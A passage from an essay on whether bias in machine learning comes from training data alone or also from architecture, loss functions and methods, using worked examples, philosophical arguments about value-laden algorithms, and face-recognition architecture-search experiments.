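In practice the result is worse. Gradient descent cannot easily minimise a count of errors, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. Logistic regression normally minimises log loss instead, a smooth penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. With these patients, log loss is lowest when the network gives everyone with a high reading an 80% chance of illness and everyone with a low reading a 20% chance, regardless of group. Those probabilities make it wrong about all twenty people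 in B.

The clinic now adds one hidden layer with two units, keeping the same patients and inputs. The first unit computes x + g. The second computes x + g − 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is the first minus twice the second. For the four rows of the table, this gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is correct for everyone.

The test also involves retraining. If A has 20 patients and B has 80, getting one of A's rows wrong causes the fewest errors, so the errors move to A. The next table assumes that training succeeds in minimising the number of errors.

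| Network | 80 A, 20 B | 50 A, 50 B | 20 A, 80 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 10 errors, all in B | 25 errors, all in one group | 10 errors, all in A |
| One hidden layer | none | none | none |

So premise 2 is true in this example, but the conclusion does not follow. The data determine which group bears the error, but some error is unavoidable because the layer is missing. Someone who ran only the retraining test would see the disadvantage move from B to A and reasonably blame the data, without learning that another design would have removed the disadvantage.

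The results in the middle column count against LeCun's remedy of showing the network each category equally often. Balancing the groups raises the minimum number of errors from 10 to 25, and all of them are still in one group. With log loss, the network gives every patient a 50% chance of illness, which treats the groups alike but is useless to the clinic.

One might object that the example breaks premise 3, because g is a feature about people. But removing g makes the architectures equal only by making the good one as bad as the other. The network's only input is then the reading, and among patients with a high reading there are 40 from A who are ill and 10 from B who are not. No number of hidden layers can separate patients with identical inputs, so the best any design can do is follow A's rule and misclassify everyone in B. To do better, the clinic would have to restore g or measure something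 else.

A real algorithm, though not a neural network, had a similar restriction. The UK used it to adjust students' grades in 2020, when COVID-19 led to the cancellation of final school exams. According to *Fuck the Algorithm*, the model could not give anyone the top grade at a school where no earlier student had earned it, however good that student's own record was. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. The historical data covered every school. The problem was that the model could not represent an exceptional student at a school with ordinary past results.

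Retraining does not always move the disadvantage from one group to the other. Suppose A's rule is unchanged, but a patient in B is ill when exactly one of two readings is high. If all four combinations of readings are equally common, a network with no hidden layer gets at least a quarter of B wrong, even when the clinic trains it on B alone. The same network makes no mistakes on A when trained on A alone. The clinic could fix the problem by adding an input that records whether exactly one reading is high, but that is a hand-made feature, which modern designs were meant to make unnecessary.

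### Average faces and typical faces

The objective can produce a disparity in the same way. Suppose 80 faces have brightness 1 and 20 have brightness 0, and a blurred input gives no hint of which is which. The network must therefore predict one brightness, p, for all of them. Under squared error the total loss is

80(1 − p)² + 20p²

which is smallest at p = 0.8, the mean. Under absolute error it is

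80(1 − p) + 20p = 80 − 60p

which keeps falling until p reaches 1, the median. The photographs and the network are the same in both cases. With squared error the minority comes out much too bright and the majority slightly too dark. With absolute error the majority comes out exactly right and the minority is as wrong as it can be.

In June 2020 the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi used these two losses to answer LeCun. El Mhamdi tweeted that if PULSE's designers trained on the whole American population, squared error would make almost everyone look white, while with absolute error more people might look Black. El Mhamdi is right that a choice of loss can create bias. But in the example above, absolute error favors the majority more than squared error does. This happens whenever more than half the faces share one brightness, because the median then equals that brightness.

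El Mhamdi's version can happen if no single value has a majority. With 45 faces at brightness 1, 30 at 0.2 and 25 at 0, the mean is 0.51 and the median is 0.2. So even someone who knows that the loss matters has to look at the data to tell which loss helps the minority.

PULSE's own search also minimises a pixel-by-pixel distance, but only between the shrunken output and the blurred input. Earlier methods compared the output with the true sharp photograph instead. Menon and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, minimising squared error in these methods produces an average of all the realistic sharp images that shrink to the blurred input, weighted by their frequency in the dataset. They write that the resulting lack of detail "cannot be fixed simply by changing the architecture of the network". This supports LeCun's view of architecture, since every sufficiently capable network ends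 up at the same average. But a different loss would lead the same network to a different face, so the result doesn't show that only the data matter.

*Fuck the Algorithm* takes another example from Ghadiri and colleagues. The k-means algorithm sorts points into k clusters by placing k centres so that the total distance from points to their nearest centre is small. If there is one large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and k is 2, the algorithm places both centres inside the large group and treats the small one as outliers. The points are artificial, so nobody collected them unfairly. A small change to the objective gives each group its own centre.

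### Cats, dogs and two ways of guessing

The cats-and-dogs experiment by Jalal and colleagues resembles this test but uses real pictures. They trained the StyleGAN2 generator on three mixes of the two animals, then used each trained generator to sharpen blurred pictures in two ways: with PULSE, and with their own random method, Posterior Sampling. Within each row of the next table, the generator's data, architecture and weights are the same, and only the reconstruction method changes. Their comparison on human faces is less informative here because it also used a different kind of generator for each method.

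The table gives the percentage of animals that were reconstructed as the wrong species when the blurred picture was 8 by 8 pixels. The percentages are calculated from the team's published error counts. The test set had the same mix of animals as the training set.

| Cats in training | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Posterior Sampling: cats wrong | Posterior Sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
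| 20% | 81% | 2% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 32% | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 98% | 14% | 75% |

The columns support premise 2. With either method, the minority species does worse, whichever species that is. The rows show the effect of the method. Switching from PULSE to Posterior Sampling cuts the gap between the species by at least 35 points when the data is skewed, but when it is balanced the gap is about 4 or 5 points with either method.

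Balancing the data did not remove all the bias. When Jalal and colleagues reduced each picture to a single pixel, PULSE with the balanced generator got 64% of cats and 37% of dogs wrong. Posterior Sampling got about half of each wrong, as random guessing would.

Posterior Sampling is fairer in that it makes similar numbers of errors in each direction. In the 20% row, it turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, although that means it failed 56% of cats and only 12% of dogs. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group has a majority and the blur can hide which images belong to it, no method can both keep the groups' proportions in the output and give every group the same error rate. For example, if a method gets 10% of 80 dogs and 10% of 20 cats wrong, 8 dogs become cats but only 2 cats become dogs, so the output has 74 dogs and 26 cats.

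For the 100 faces from earlier, always guessing the majority's brightness makes 20 errors, all in the minority. Guessing at random with odds of 80 to 20 makes, on average, 16 errors in each group, or 32 in total. Guessing with even odds makes 10 errors in the minority and 40 in the majority, again on average, which equalises the error rates at 50% but raises the total to 50. Which method is best depends on what kind of error matters and to whom, and someone has to decide that before choosing a method.

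### Why shares of blame do not add up

LeCun's fallback position was that data are the *primary* source of bias, which sounds like a claim that data account for the largest share, perhaps 70%, and everything else for the remaining 30%. Raginsky objected that the parts of a learning system interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the state of another. If so, there may be no way to assign each part a separate share of the bias.

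When cats make up 20% of the data, PULSE has a gap of 79 percentage points between the species. Balancing the data while keeping PULSE reduces the gap by 75 points, and changing the method while keeping the skewed data reduces it by 35. These reductions add up to 110 points, more than the whole gap. The order of the changes also matters. An engineer who changes the method first will correctly measure a 35-point reduction from it, while one who balances the data first will correctly find that changing the method then makes almost no difference.

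The 100 patients are an even clearer case. Adding a hidden layer removes every error, and so does training and using the simple network on A alone. If a factor is "responsible" for the errors that changing it would have removed, each factor is responsible for 100% of them. The errors therefore can't be divided into a share that comes from the data and a share that comes from the architecture.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, seem at first to offer a way round this, because they split the difference in error between two groups into three parts that do add up. "Noise" is error that no model could avoid with the available inputs. "Variance" is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. "Bias", in the statistical sense, is how far the model's typical prediction lies from the best possible one. The split is useful because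 each part suggests a different remedy: measuring more variables for noise, collecting more examples for variance, and choosing a more flexible model for bias.

But the three parts are kinds of error, and they don't separate the error caused by the data from the error caused by the design. For the network with no hidden layer, all the error is bias in this sense. That error falls on B when A is larger and on A when B is larger, so the bias term depends on the data as well as the model.

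We can answer the narrower question of which differences among a particular collection of systems go along with differences in bias. Ghate and colleagues asked this and found that differences in dataset did. But the answer depends on the collection. If we surveyed networks using the clinic's patients and every network had a hidden layer, we would find that architecture made no difference. Adding some logistic regressions would change that finding, even though the patients were the same.

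The same caution applies to dividing blame between data and programmers. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) reasonably treats both as likely contributors to algorithmic bias, but that doesn't mean each accounts for a fixed percentage of it.

### What a defender can still say

A defender's first reply is that nobody builds serious systems from networks with no hidden layer. Modern networks have many layers and millions of weights or more, so they can easily represent different rules for different groups. Chen and colleagues partly agree, since they call a model "not flexible enough to fit both protected groups" a typical problem of linear models, which include logistic regression.

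This reply greatly weakens the example of the 100 patients as a criticism of current practice. The example still counts against LeCun's sentence as written, because logistic regression was the first design on the list. The reply also covers only what a network *can* represent. A network with enough capacity for both groups may still fail to learn the smaller group's pattern from a few examples, and two large designs may differ in how often that happens. Measuring that difference requires experiments that change the network and keep the photographs the same.

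LeCun could also point to the word "intrinsically". The network with no hidden layer favours whichever group is larger, not group A as such, and nothing in its design mentions either group. That seems right, and it is the best defence of his sentence. But an electoral rule that gives no seats to parties with under 5% of the vote is a rule against small parties, even though it names no party and would shut out different ones in a different election. A small party would be right to complain about the rule as well as the voters. The patients whose illness depends on two readings are a further difficulty for this defence, because in their case group B stays at a disadvantage whatever the proportions.

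The most practical reply is that data remain the easiest thing to change. A team can often add photographs without redesigning anything, and this can work well. When Chen and colleagues predicted people's incomes from census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men and women in how often the model missed high earners by 40%. When they predicted book ratings from reviews, they estimated that collecting more data on authors of the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

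But for the opposite error in the income task, wrongly predicting a high income, the estimated gap would still be about 8 percentage points even with unlimited data of the same kind. The largest group also did not always get the most accurate predictions. Among intensive care patients, predictions of death were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 71%.

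Even when a problem is in the data, knowing what to change can be difficult too. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers with such a problem. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and solves the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a program that rates job candidates and marks women down. This engineer also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the program learned from human ratings and the new examples came with the same kind of ratings as the old.

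Sometimes even the direction of the bias is unclear. In an economic model in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), managers discriminate against African American applicants, so only the strongest of them get jobs. A program that predicts performance is trained on this unusually good group, so it hires more African American applicants than it would have if the managers had been fair. A team that assumed the program had copied the managers' prejudice would correct it in the wrong direction.

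Some teams cannot easily fix their data. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues won a prize for showing, with public medical images, that gender imbalance in training data can produce biased classifiers, so they are unlikely to understate the role of data. Yet in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021), writing as researchers from Latin America, they say that collecting and curating datasets is very expensive, that public datasets reflect the places they come from, and that a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to get. Under those conditions, they recommend using the architecture, the loss and the training method to help reduce bias. Isbell had made a related complaint to LeCun in 2020, arguing that if networks learn all their own features, finding perfect data is the only way left to teach them what people already know about a problem.

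## Whether every learning method must carry social values

Building prior knowledge of a problem into a network means deciding what to assume, and several philosophers argue that evidence alone can never settle that decision. They conclude that every learning algorithm is value-laden, meaning that it rests on social, moral or political judgements as well as evidence and accuracy. If they are right, we can know that a network's design carries values without running an experiment.

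Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, grants two easy points at the start. Data from an unjust society contain traces of the injustice, and real engineers work under commercial pressure. The harder question is whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free algorithm. Johnson thinks not, for these reasons:

1. Any finite set of data fits many different generalisations.
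2. A learner therefore needs assumptions that do not come from the data.
3. To keep social values out, a designer would have to choose those assumptions by epistemic values alone, meaning qualities that help people find the truth.
4. Nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones.
5. So even an ideal designer's algorithm is value-laden.

Premise 1 describes what philosophers call underdetermination. In the spring example, a fourth measurement would rule out the curve, but other curves would still fit. The problem goes back to David Hume, who pointed out that past observations support predictions only if the future will resemble the past. Arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has is circular.

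Assuming that the future will resemble the past does little to narrow down what a learner should predict, since any two situations are alike in some respect. A learner needs more specific assumptions, such as a ConvNet's assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026) argues that ethical debate has concentrated on these specific assumptions, but that the general assumption also matters because it erodes human agency.

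The usual list of epistemic values, which comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, so most of the dispute is about whether these values are enough without social ones.

### One dose of Ambien

Johnson finds two arguments for premise 4 in the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

The justification argument is about why designers prefer one standard to another. Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with accepted ones. Longino proposes other virtues, including novelty, which favours theories that depart from them. Feminists have a political reason to want novelty where accepted theories have helped to hide gender oppression. In the same setting, a preference for consistency suits people who are content with how things are. Johnson argues that the choice between the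 two standards therefore depends on social values, and that defending Kuhn's list by its own standards would be circular. An engineer choosing between a simple model and a more flexible one faces a similar choice, and will probably defend it by citing the program's purpose and setting.

The constitutive argument applies even to designers who consult only epistemic values. Whether a theory is suitably simple depends on the world, which social values have shaped. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between men and women. It was simpler to assume one kind of body, and the researchers had a male body in mind. Twenty years later, research on driving found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose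 they should have, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

The Ambien case shows that a preference for simplicity can harm a group. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and social values are inseparable, because giving the same dose to two groups that process a drug differently is also bad pharmacology. A researcher who cared only about predicting how much of the drug stays in the blood would still have had a reason to study women separately. Similarly, the clinic with 100 patients could add a hidden layer only to improve accuracy. Johnson could answer that somebody still has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and for whom, but that answer relies on a separate argument about the consequences of mistakes.

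### Belt buckles and the cost of mistakes

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a conclusion that turns out to be false. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand more confidence in the design of a seat-belt buckle than a trouser-belt buckle. Likewise, 70% accuracy may be acceptable in a program that switches on office lights when it detects people, but not in one that stops a car for pedestrians.

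A little arithmetic shows where the ethical judgement enters. Suppose a network gives a probability p that a shape is a person. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of missing a person. Treating the shape as a person is the cheaper policy on average when

(1 − p)a < pm, or p > a / (a + m)

If missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing are equally bad, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, is above one half. If missing a pedestrian is 999 times as bad, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.001. Nobody can determine from photographs, however many they collect, whether 999 is the right figure.

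Defenders of value-free science usually reply that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. Johnson considers this reply for COMPAS, a program that gives US judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. The makers of COMPAS could say that they supply only the score and that judges make the decisions. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that it is correct, which can itself be a harmful mistake. Johnson adds that risk scores do sway judges, and that most machine learning programs also go on to classify people or cases. Even if calculating a probability could be value-free, few programs in use would be.

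This argument applies more directly to a deployed system than to an architecture. In the calculation above, the threshold depends on values, but the office and the car could use the same network with different thresholds. Values can still affect the choice of network. An engineer who gives the car a faster design, knowing that it will miss more pedestrians, has judged those misses acceptable. But that judgement is about a known use, so it doesn't show that the same layers carry the same values in every use.

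### The oatmeal theorem

Ravit Dotan tries to avoid this dependence on particular uses by starting from mathematics. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over all possible situations, with equal weight on each.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result with an example about oatmeal. Every morning someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days, there are eight possible histories. A prediction rule specifies a guess for each of the seven possible earlier records, counting the empty one, so there are 2⁷, or 128, rules.

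Two of them are "Repeat", which predicts that today's bowl will be like yesterday's, and "Switch", which predicts the opposite. Both guess T on the first day.

| What happens | Mistakes by Repeat | Mistakes by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 rules is perfect in one history, makes one mistake in three, makes two in another three and is always wrong in the remaining one. Whatever a rule guesses after a given record, the guess is wrong in exactly half of the histories that begin with that record. Every rule therefore makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions.

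The counting also works for a classifier. Suppose bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two possibilities for each, and the training data cover six of the eight kinds of bowl. The other two kinds can be labelled in four ways. Any classifier will get both kinds right for one of these labellings, one right for two, and neither right for the fourth.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues that if we assume nothing about the problem, expected accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, don't help, because we value them as signs of truth and would need accuracy to show that they work. Dotan concludes that the natural way to choose between hypotheses, in science generally, is to use non-epistemic values. In an earlier outline, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic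 Values*, Dotan (2018) explains that because the argument uses a theorem, critics cannot dismiss the result as a human failing or as a peculiarity of politically sensitive subjects.

The obvious objection is that equal weights assume past bowls, however many, don't help to predict the next one. Suppose instead that the cook is fairly consistent, so that each bowl after the first has a 90% chance of being like the one before. With an even chance on the first day, Repeat makes 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 mistakes on average, while Switch makes 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3. Equal weights replace the 90% with 50%, which makes all learning methods equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier description of such a universe as one "in which learning is impossible."

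Wolpert answered that users of an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify giving possible worlds equal weight, or assigning them probabilities at all. They seem right, because not knowing which history will happen is different from knowing that all histories are equally likely.

Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also deny that the theorems make all hypotheses equally accurate on average. They point to Robot Scientist, an automated system that proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values are involved in how it constructs and tests hypotheses. The example is useful but won't persuade Johnson, who could look for social values in its designers' choices.

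A weaker theorem holds without the equal weights. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, Repeat is wrong every day in the history NTN, while a rule that guesses N first and then switches each day is always right. This is enough to establish Dotan's claim that a learner needs more than data, but that claim was already premise 2 of Johnson's argument. The theorem doesn't show that the assumptions a learner needs beyond data must involve social values.

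### Sterkenburg's answer

In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2024) argued that underdetermination in general is not enough to conclude that algorithms are value-laden. In the substantially revised version of December 2025, Sterkenburg still finds Johnson's and Dotan's arguments too quick, but agrees that judgements that are not purely epistemic are unavoidable in practice.

The revised paper first argues that algorithms make no design choices, so a claim that an algorithm is value-laden must be about its designers' choices. The claim is trivially true of everything in use if it means only that values led someone to start the project, or that the results affect people. Sterkenburg therefore asks what reasons designers have for their choices, and distinguishes reasons that motivate a choice from reasons that justify it. For example, a politician who owns a nursing home may vote for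 better elderly care to make money, although the needs of the elderly would justify the vote.

Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and an inductive bias for the problem at hand. Take the rule called empirical risk minimisation. A designer supplies a class H of possible classifiers, and the rule selects one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If H is limited enough, and the training examples and future cases come independently from the same source, then with enough examples it is very likely that

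error of the selected classifier ≤ lowest error of any classifier in H + ε

where ε is a small margin and "error" means the chance of a mistake on a new case. The guarantee holds whatever the source is like. So there is a good epistemic reason to minimise mistakes in training and not, say, to maximise them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a model-relative justification, because it shows that the rule works well relative to H, not that H is a good choice.

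Designers can also have epistemic reasons for choosing H. Sterkenburg adapts an example from chemistry. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic crystal form can infer the form of all samples of a salt from a single sample. The assumption that takes the chemist beyond the data is a belief about crystals. A designer may likewise choose a class of classifiers because it seems likely to contain an accurate one for the problem.

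Someone can ask what justifies the belief about crystals, and what justifies that justification, until the epistemic reasons run out. Johnson and Dotan expect social values to fill the gap. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume's argument leaves our assumptions without any ultimate justification, social values cannot supply one either, because if they could, they would solve the problem of induction. This reply is strong, since wanting a fairer society gives nobody a reason to think that four weights will stretch the spring by 8 centimetres rather than 14.

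Johnson gives a possible answer in a footnote, that people must stop asking for justifications somewhere and that the decision to stop is practical. But a person can rely on an assumption without deciding to stop questioning it. And even a practical decision to stop, such as one made to meet a deadline, need not favour any view about how to treat people.

Even if Sterkenburg's split shows that a choice had epistemic reasons, the choice may still be harmful. The guarantee compares the selected classifier only with the best one in H. For the clinic's network with no hidden layer, the best one still makes 10 errors, all in group B. A designer could therefore have excellent epistemic reasons for the learning rule and still get that result.

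### LeCun's digit recogniser

Sterkenburg's main example is an early ConvNet that LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained to read digits from US zip codes (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, 1989). The network rejected about 9% of the digits as too uncertain and misread 1%. They described the architecture as "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task."

In this system, training approximates the general learning rule, and the architecture supplies H, because it determines which classifiers the network can produce by adjusting its weights. The team wanted as few adjustable weights as possible without losing too much of the network's power, so they used what they knew about shapes. Small local features, such as the end of a stroke, help to identify a digit. A detector for such a feature is likely to be useful anywhere in the image, and a 7 shifted slightly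 to the left is still a 7.

A ConvNet's sliding filters build in these assumptions. The images were 16 by 16 pixels, so 64 units that each had a separate weight for every pixel would need 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights. They need only 25 if they share one filter of 5 by 5 pixels. The smaller network can represent far fewer functions, but the designers expected the excluded ones to be poor at reading digits. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), by the same team, explains that such constraints can greatly improve how well a network generalises.

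These reasons concern images, not the people who wrote the digits. They do not contradict LeCun's later claim of neutrality, which left inductive bias aside, but they do show that his own architecture had substantial assumptions built into it.

Sterkenburg does not present the project as value-free. Somebody decided that reading zip codes by machine was worthwhile, although it might replace the people who did that work. Somebody also accepted mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office as representative enough, and the team noted mistakes on writing styles missing from the training set. Evidence did not settle every detail of the learning algorithm either. The team minimised squared error, which suits gradient descent better than a count of mistakes does. They also had to choose activation functions and a way to set the starting weights, and other choices might have worked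 as well.

Sterkenburg also concedes that real projects do not neatly separate defining a problem from designing an algorithm to solve it. The choice of loss function belongs to both, and if decisions throughout a project affect one another, social and ethical considerations plausibly influence the algorithm too. Another concession is that the inductive bias of today's very large networks seems to depend on the optimiser as well as the architecture, which blurs the split between general rule and local assumption. Sterkenburg largely sets aside inductive risk, while noting that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument for values in science.

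Whether these concessions amount to agreement with Johnson depends on what counts as a value. Ease of computation is a practical reason for choosing a function, so the choice isn't purely epistemic, but it isn't obviously social, moral or political either. Sterkenburg leaves open whether to treat such reasons separately. It seems better to separate them, because otherwise "value-laden" would describe a method that favors easily computed functions as well as one that favors men.

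Choices made for practical reasons can still affect groups unequally. In the clinic's network with no hidden layer, choosing log loss for convenience doubles the errors in group B, even if no one holds any view about group B.

### Values without bias, and bias without values

If Johnson is right that every learning algorithm is value-laden, it still doesn't follow that every algorithm, or any particular one, is biased against a group. Johnson writes in a footnote that a preference for simplicity would have favoured women if society had treated women as the standard case. Researchers unavoidably either favour some group or adopt an egalitarian sample. An algorithm with egalitarian values is as value-laden as one that favours men, but it may put nobody at an unfair disadvantage.

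Designers sometimes introduce values to reduce a disparity. Johnson discusses a method by the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum for making predictions of reoffending that don't differ by race. Users must set the largest difference they will allow between groups. Johndrow and Lum set it at zero, partly because arrest records are a biased measure of who commits crimes, and left it to policymakers and ethicists to evaluate that choice. Johnson welcomes the openness about values but doubts that equal predictions are always fair. Men and women reoffend at different rates, for example, so making their predictions equal might be a mistake.

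The reverse is also possible. A clinic with few patients might leave out the hidden layer because a smaller class of classifiers comes with a stronger guarantee. That is a respectable epistemic reason, yet all the errors could still fall on group B. The disparity may or may not be unfair, but asking about the designer's motives would not have revealed it.

We also can't use a claim that is true of every algorithm to decide which ones to avoid. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* takes it as settled that all machine learning systems are value-laden, and asks how to tell legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones. It proposes judging whether a system suits a particular purpose, including its users and the circumstances in which they work. By that standard, nobody can approve or reject a system without considering how it will be used. For example, a medical program may score well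 on several datasets and still be unsuitable for a hospital where doctors trust it too much.

So showing that an algorithm is value-laden never establishes bias by itself. It can support a claim of bias if someone also identifies the value, shows that it ranks one group's interests too low, and shows that the design produces worse outcomes for that group as a result. The Ambien example is convincing because researchers eventually measured the drug's effects on women. Without that evidence, the preference for a single dose would have been only a reason to investigate.

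Johnson's conclusion is also limited to algorithms that replace or assist human decisions, use real-world data and affect people. Johnson sets aside imaginary algorithms that run on invented data and have no connection with real use. An untrained architecture makes no decisions and uses no data, so on a strict reading it falls outside the argument. But LeCun's network was part of an attempt to solve a postal problem even before its training began, so it would be odd to call it a purely academic abstraction at that stage.

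Suppose two neural network architectures are identical. A company designed one for passport gates after discussing cost, speed and acceptable errors. A student's program produced the other by choosing layers at random for an exercise, and nobody uses it. If being value-laden depends on the designers' reasons, only the company's architecture is value-laden. Yet if both were trained in the same way on the same photographs, they would give the same result for each traveller, and any group that one recognised less well, the other would too. The company's reasons are part of the design's history, and inspecting the layers would neither reveal them nor rule out a disparity.

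## Face recognition experiments that change the network and keep the data

The most direct test of LeCun's claim about networks is to change the network while keeping the same photographs. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first large-scale experiment of this kind. They concluded that biases are "actually inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their experiments support part of this conclusion, which directly contradicts LeCun.

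### Twenty-nine networks and the same photographs

The task was identification, which means finding the person in a new photograph among a gallery of many people. (A passport gate does verification, which compares only two photographs.) The software picks the gallery photograph whose list of numbers is closest to the new one's, and it makes an error when that photograph shows somebody else.

Dooley and colleagues took 29 architectures from a public library. Some were convolutional networks, and others were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and update each patch using information from all the others. The photographs came from two collections that researchers had gathered from the web: CelebA, with about 200,000 images of 10,177 people, and VGGFace2, with 3.1 million images of 9,131 people. The team used a gender-balanced subset of each, so the networks could not do worse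 on women simply because there were fewer of them.

The researchers trained each architecture in 9 to 13 ways, for a total of 355 runs. The runs combined three losses (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) with different optimisers and learning rates. Some combinations were used for every architecture, and those runs provide the comparison needed to test LeCun's claim.

The team's main measure of the gap between men and women was rank disparity. The rank of a photograph is the number of photographs of other people that lie closer to it than any photograph of the same person does, so a correct match has rank 0. Then

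rank disparity = |R(men) − R(women)|

where R is a group's average rank. Suppose four photographs of men have ranks 0, 0, 0 and 2, and four photographs of women have ranks 0, 0, 1 and 7. The averages are 0.5 and 2, so the rank disparity is 1.5. If the last woman's rank were 1 instead of 7, the women's average would also be 0.5 and the rank disparity would be zero, although the software would still fail on two women and only one man. The measure also hides which gender does worse, because it ignores the sign of the difference. Two designs with the same score might favour opposite groups.

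Different architectures produced different rank disparities. Among models with an error below 30%, error correlated only weakly with rank disparity (0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2), so a developer who picks the most accurate network can't count on low disparity. Accuracy and low disparity conflicted less on VGGFace2, where the models with the lowest errors also had low disparity.

The best settings depended on the architecture. Xception65 gave its best trade-offs with the ArcFace loss and either optimiser, while Inception-ResNet needed a different loss and one particular optimiser. Anyone who ranks architectures by fairness has to choose the settings first, and a different choice might change the ranking.

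### Searching 729 designs

The team then searched automatically for a fairer network, a method known as neural architecture search. They started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error in the first experiment. It was also Pareto-optimal on both datasets, meaning that no other model beat it on error or disparity without doing worse on the other.

A DPN repeats the same small block many times, and each block contains three operations. For each operation, the search could choose a filter covering 1 by 1, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels, with normalisation (rescaling the numbers passing through the network to a standard range) before it, after it or not at all. That gives nine options per operation and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible blocks. The search program, SMAC, also chose the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate. To save time, it gave candidates short training runs first and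 gave longer runs only to promising ones. Even so, the whole project took about 88,000 hours of graphics processor time, which makes it expensive to repeat.

The search produced three designs for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. The next table compares them with existing models before and after label flipping, a standard remedy that deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the group the network recognises better.

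| Model | Dataset | Error | Rank disparity | Error after flipping | Rank disparity after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_000 | CelebA | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
| SMAC_010 | CelebA | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| SMAC_680 | CelebA | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |
| ArcFace baseline | CelebA | 11.30% | 4.60 | 13.56% | 2.70 |
| SMAC_301 | VGGFace2 | 3.66% | 0.23 | 4.95% | 0.18 |
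| DPN | VGGFace2 | 3.56% | 0.27 | 5.87% | 0.32 |
| ReXNet | VGGFace2 | 4.09% | 0.27 | 5.73% | 0.45 |

On CelebA, the new designs had less than half the rank disparity of the ArcFace baseline. The paper's text gives that baseline's error as 4.35%, not 11.30%, so the size of the gain in accuracy is unclear. On VGGFace2, the improvement over an ordinary DPN was small. The paper gives the DPN's error as 3.56% in one table and 3.98% in another. If the lower figure is right, the DPN was slightly more accurate than the design meant to replace it.

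The trained models found by the search also did well on photographs labelled by race and age. On the race test set, they were Pareto-optimal on all five of the team's fairness measures. They beat every other model outright on three of the five after training on CelebA, and on two after training on VGGFace2. On a test set divided into four age groups, SMAC_301 had a gap of 18.8 percentage points in accuracy between groups, against 21.1 to 28.9 for three existing models. That gap is still not fair, but the search had accounted only for gender, not age.

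To look for a possible explanation, the team tested how well a small classifier could tell men from women using each network's last layer. It was right 70% of the time with SMAC_301 and 86% to 91% of the time with ordinary DPNs.

### How much of this is inherent?

A bias inherent to a design should persist when other things change. The first experiment supports the weaker claim that different networks can have different gaps when trained with the same photographs, loss, optimiser and learning rate. That result still counts against a simple reading of LeCun's remark.

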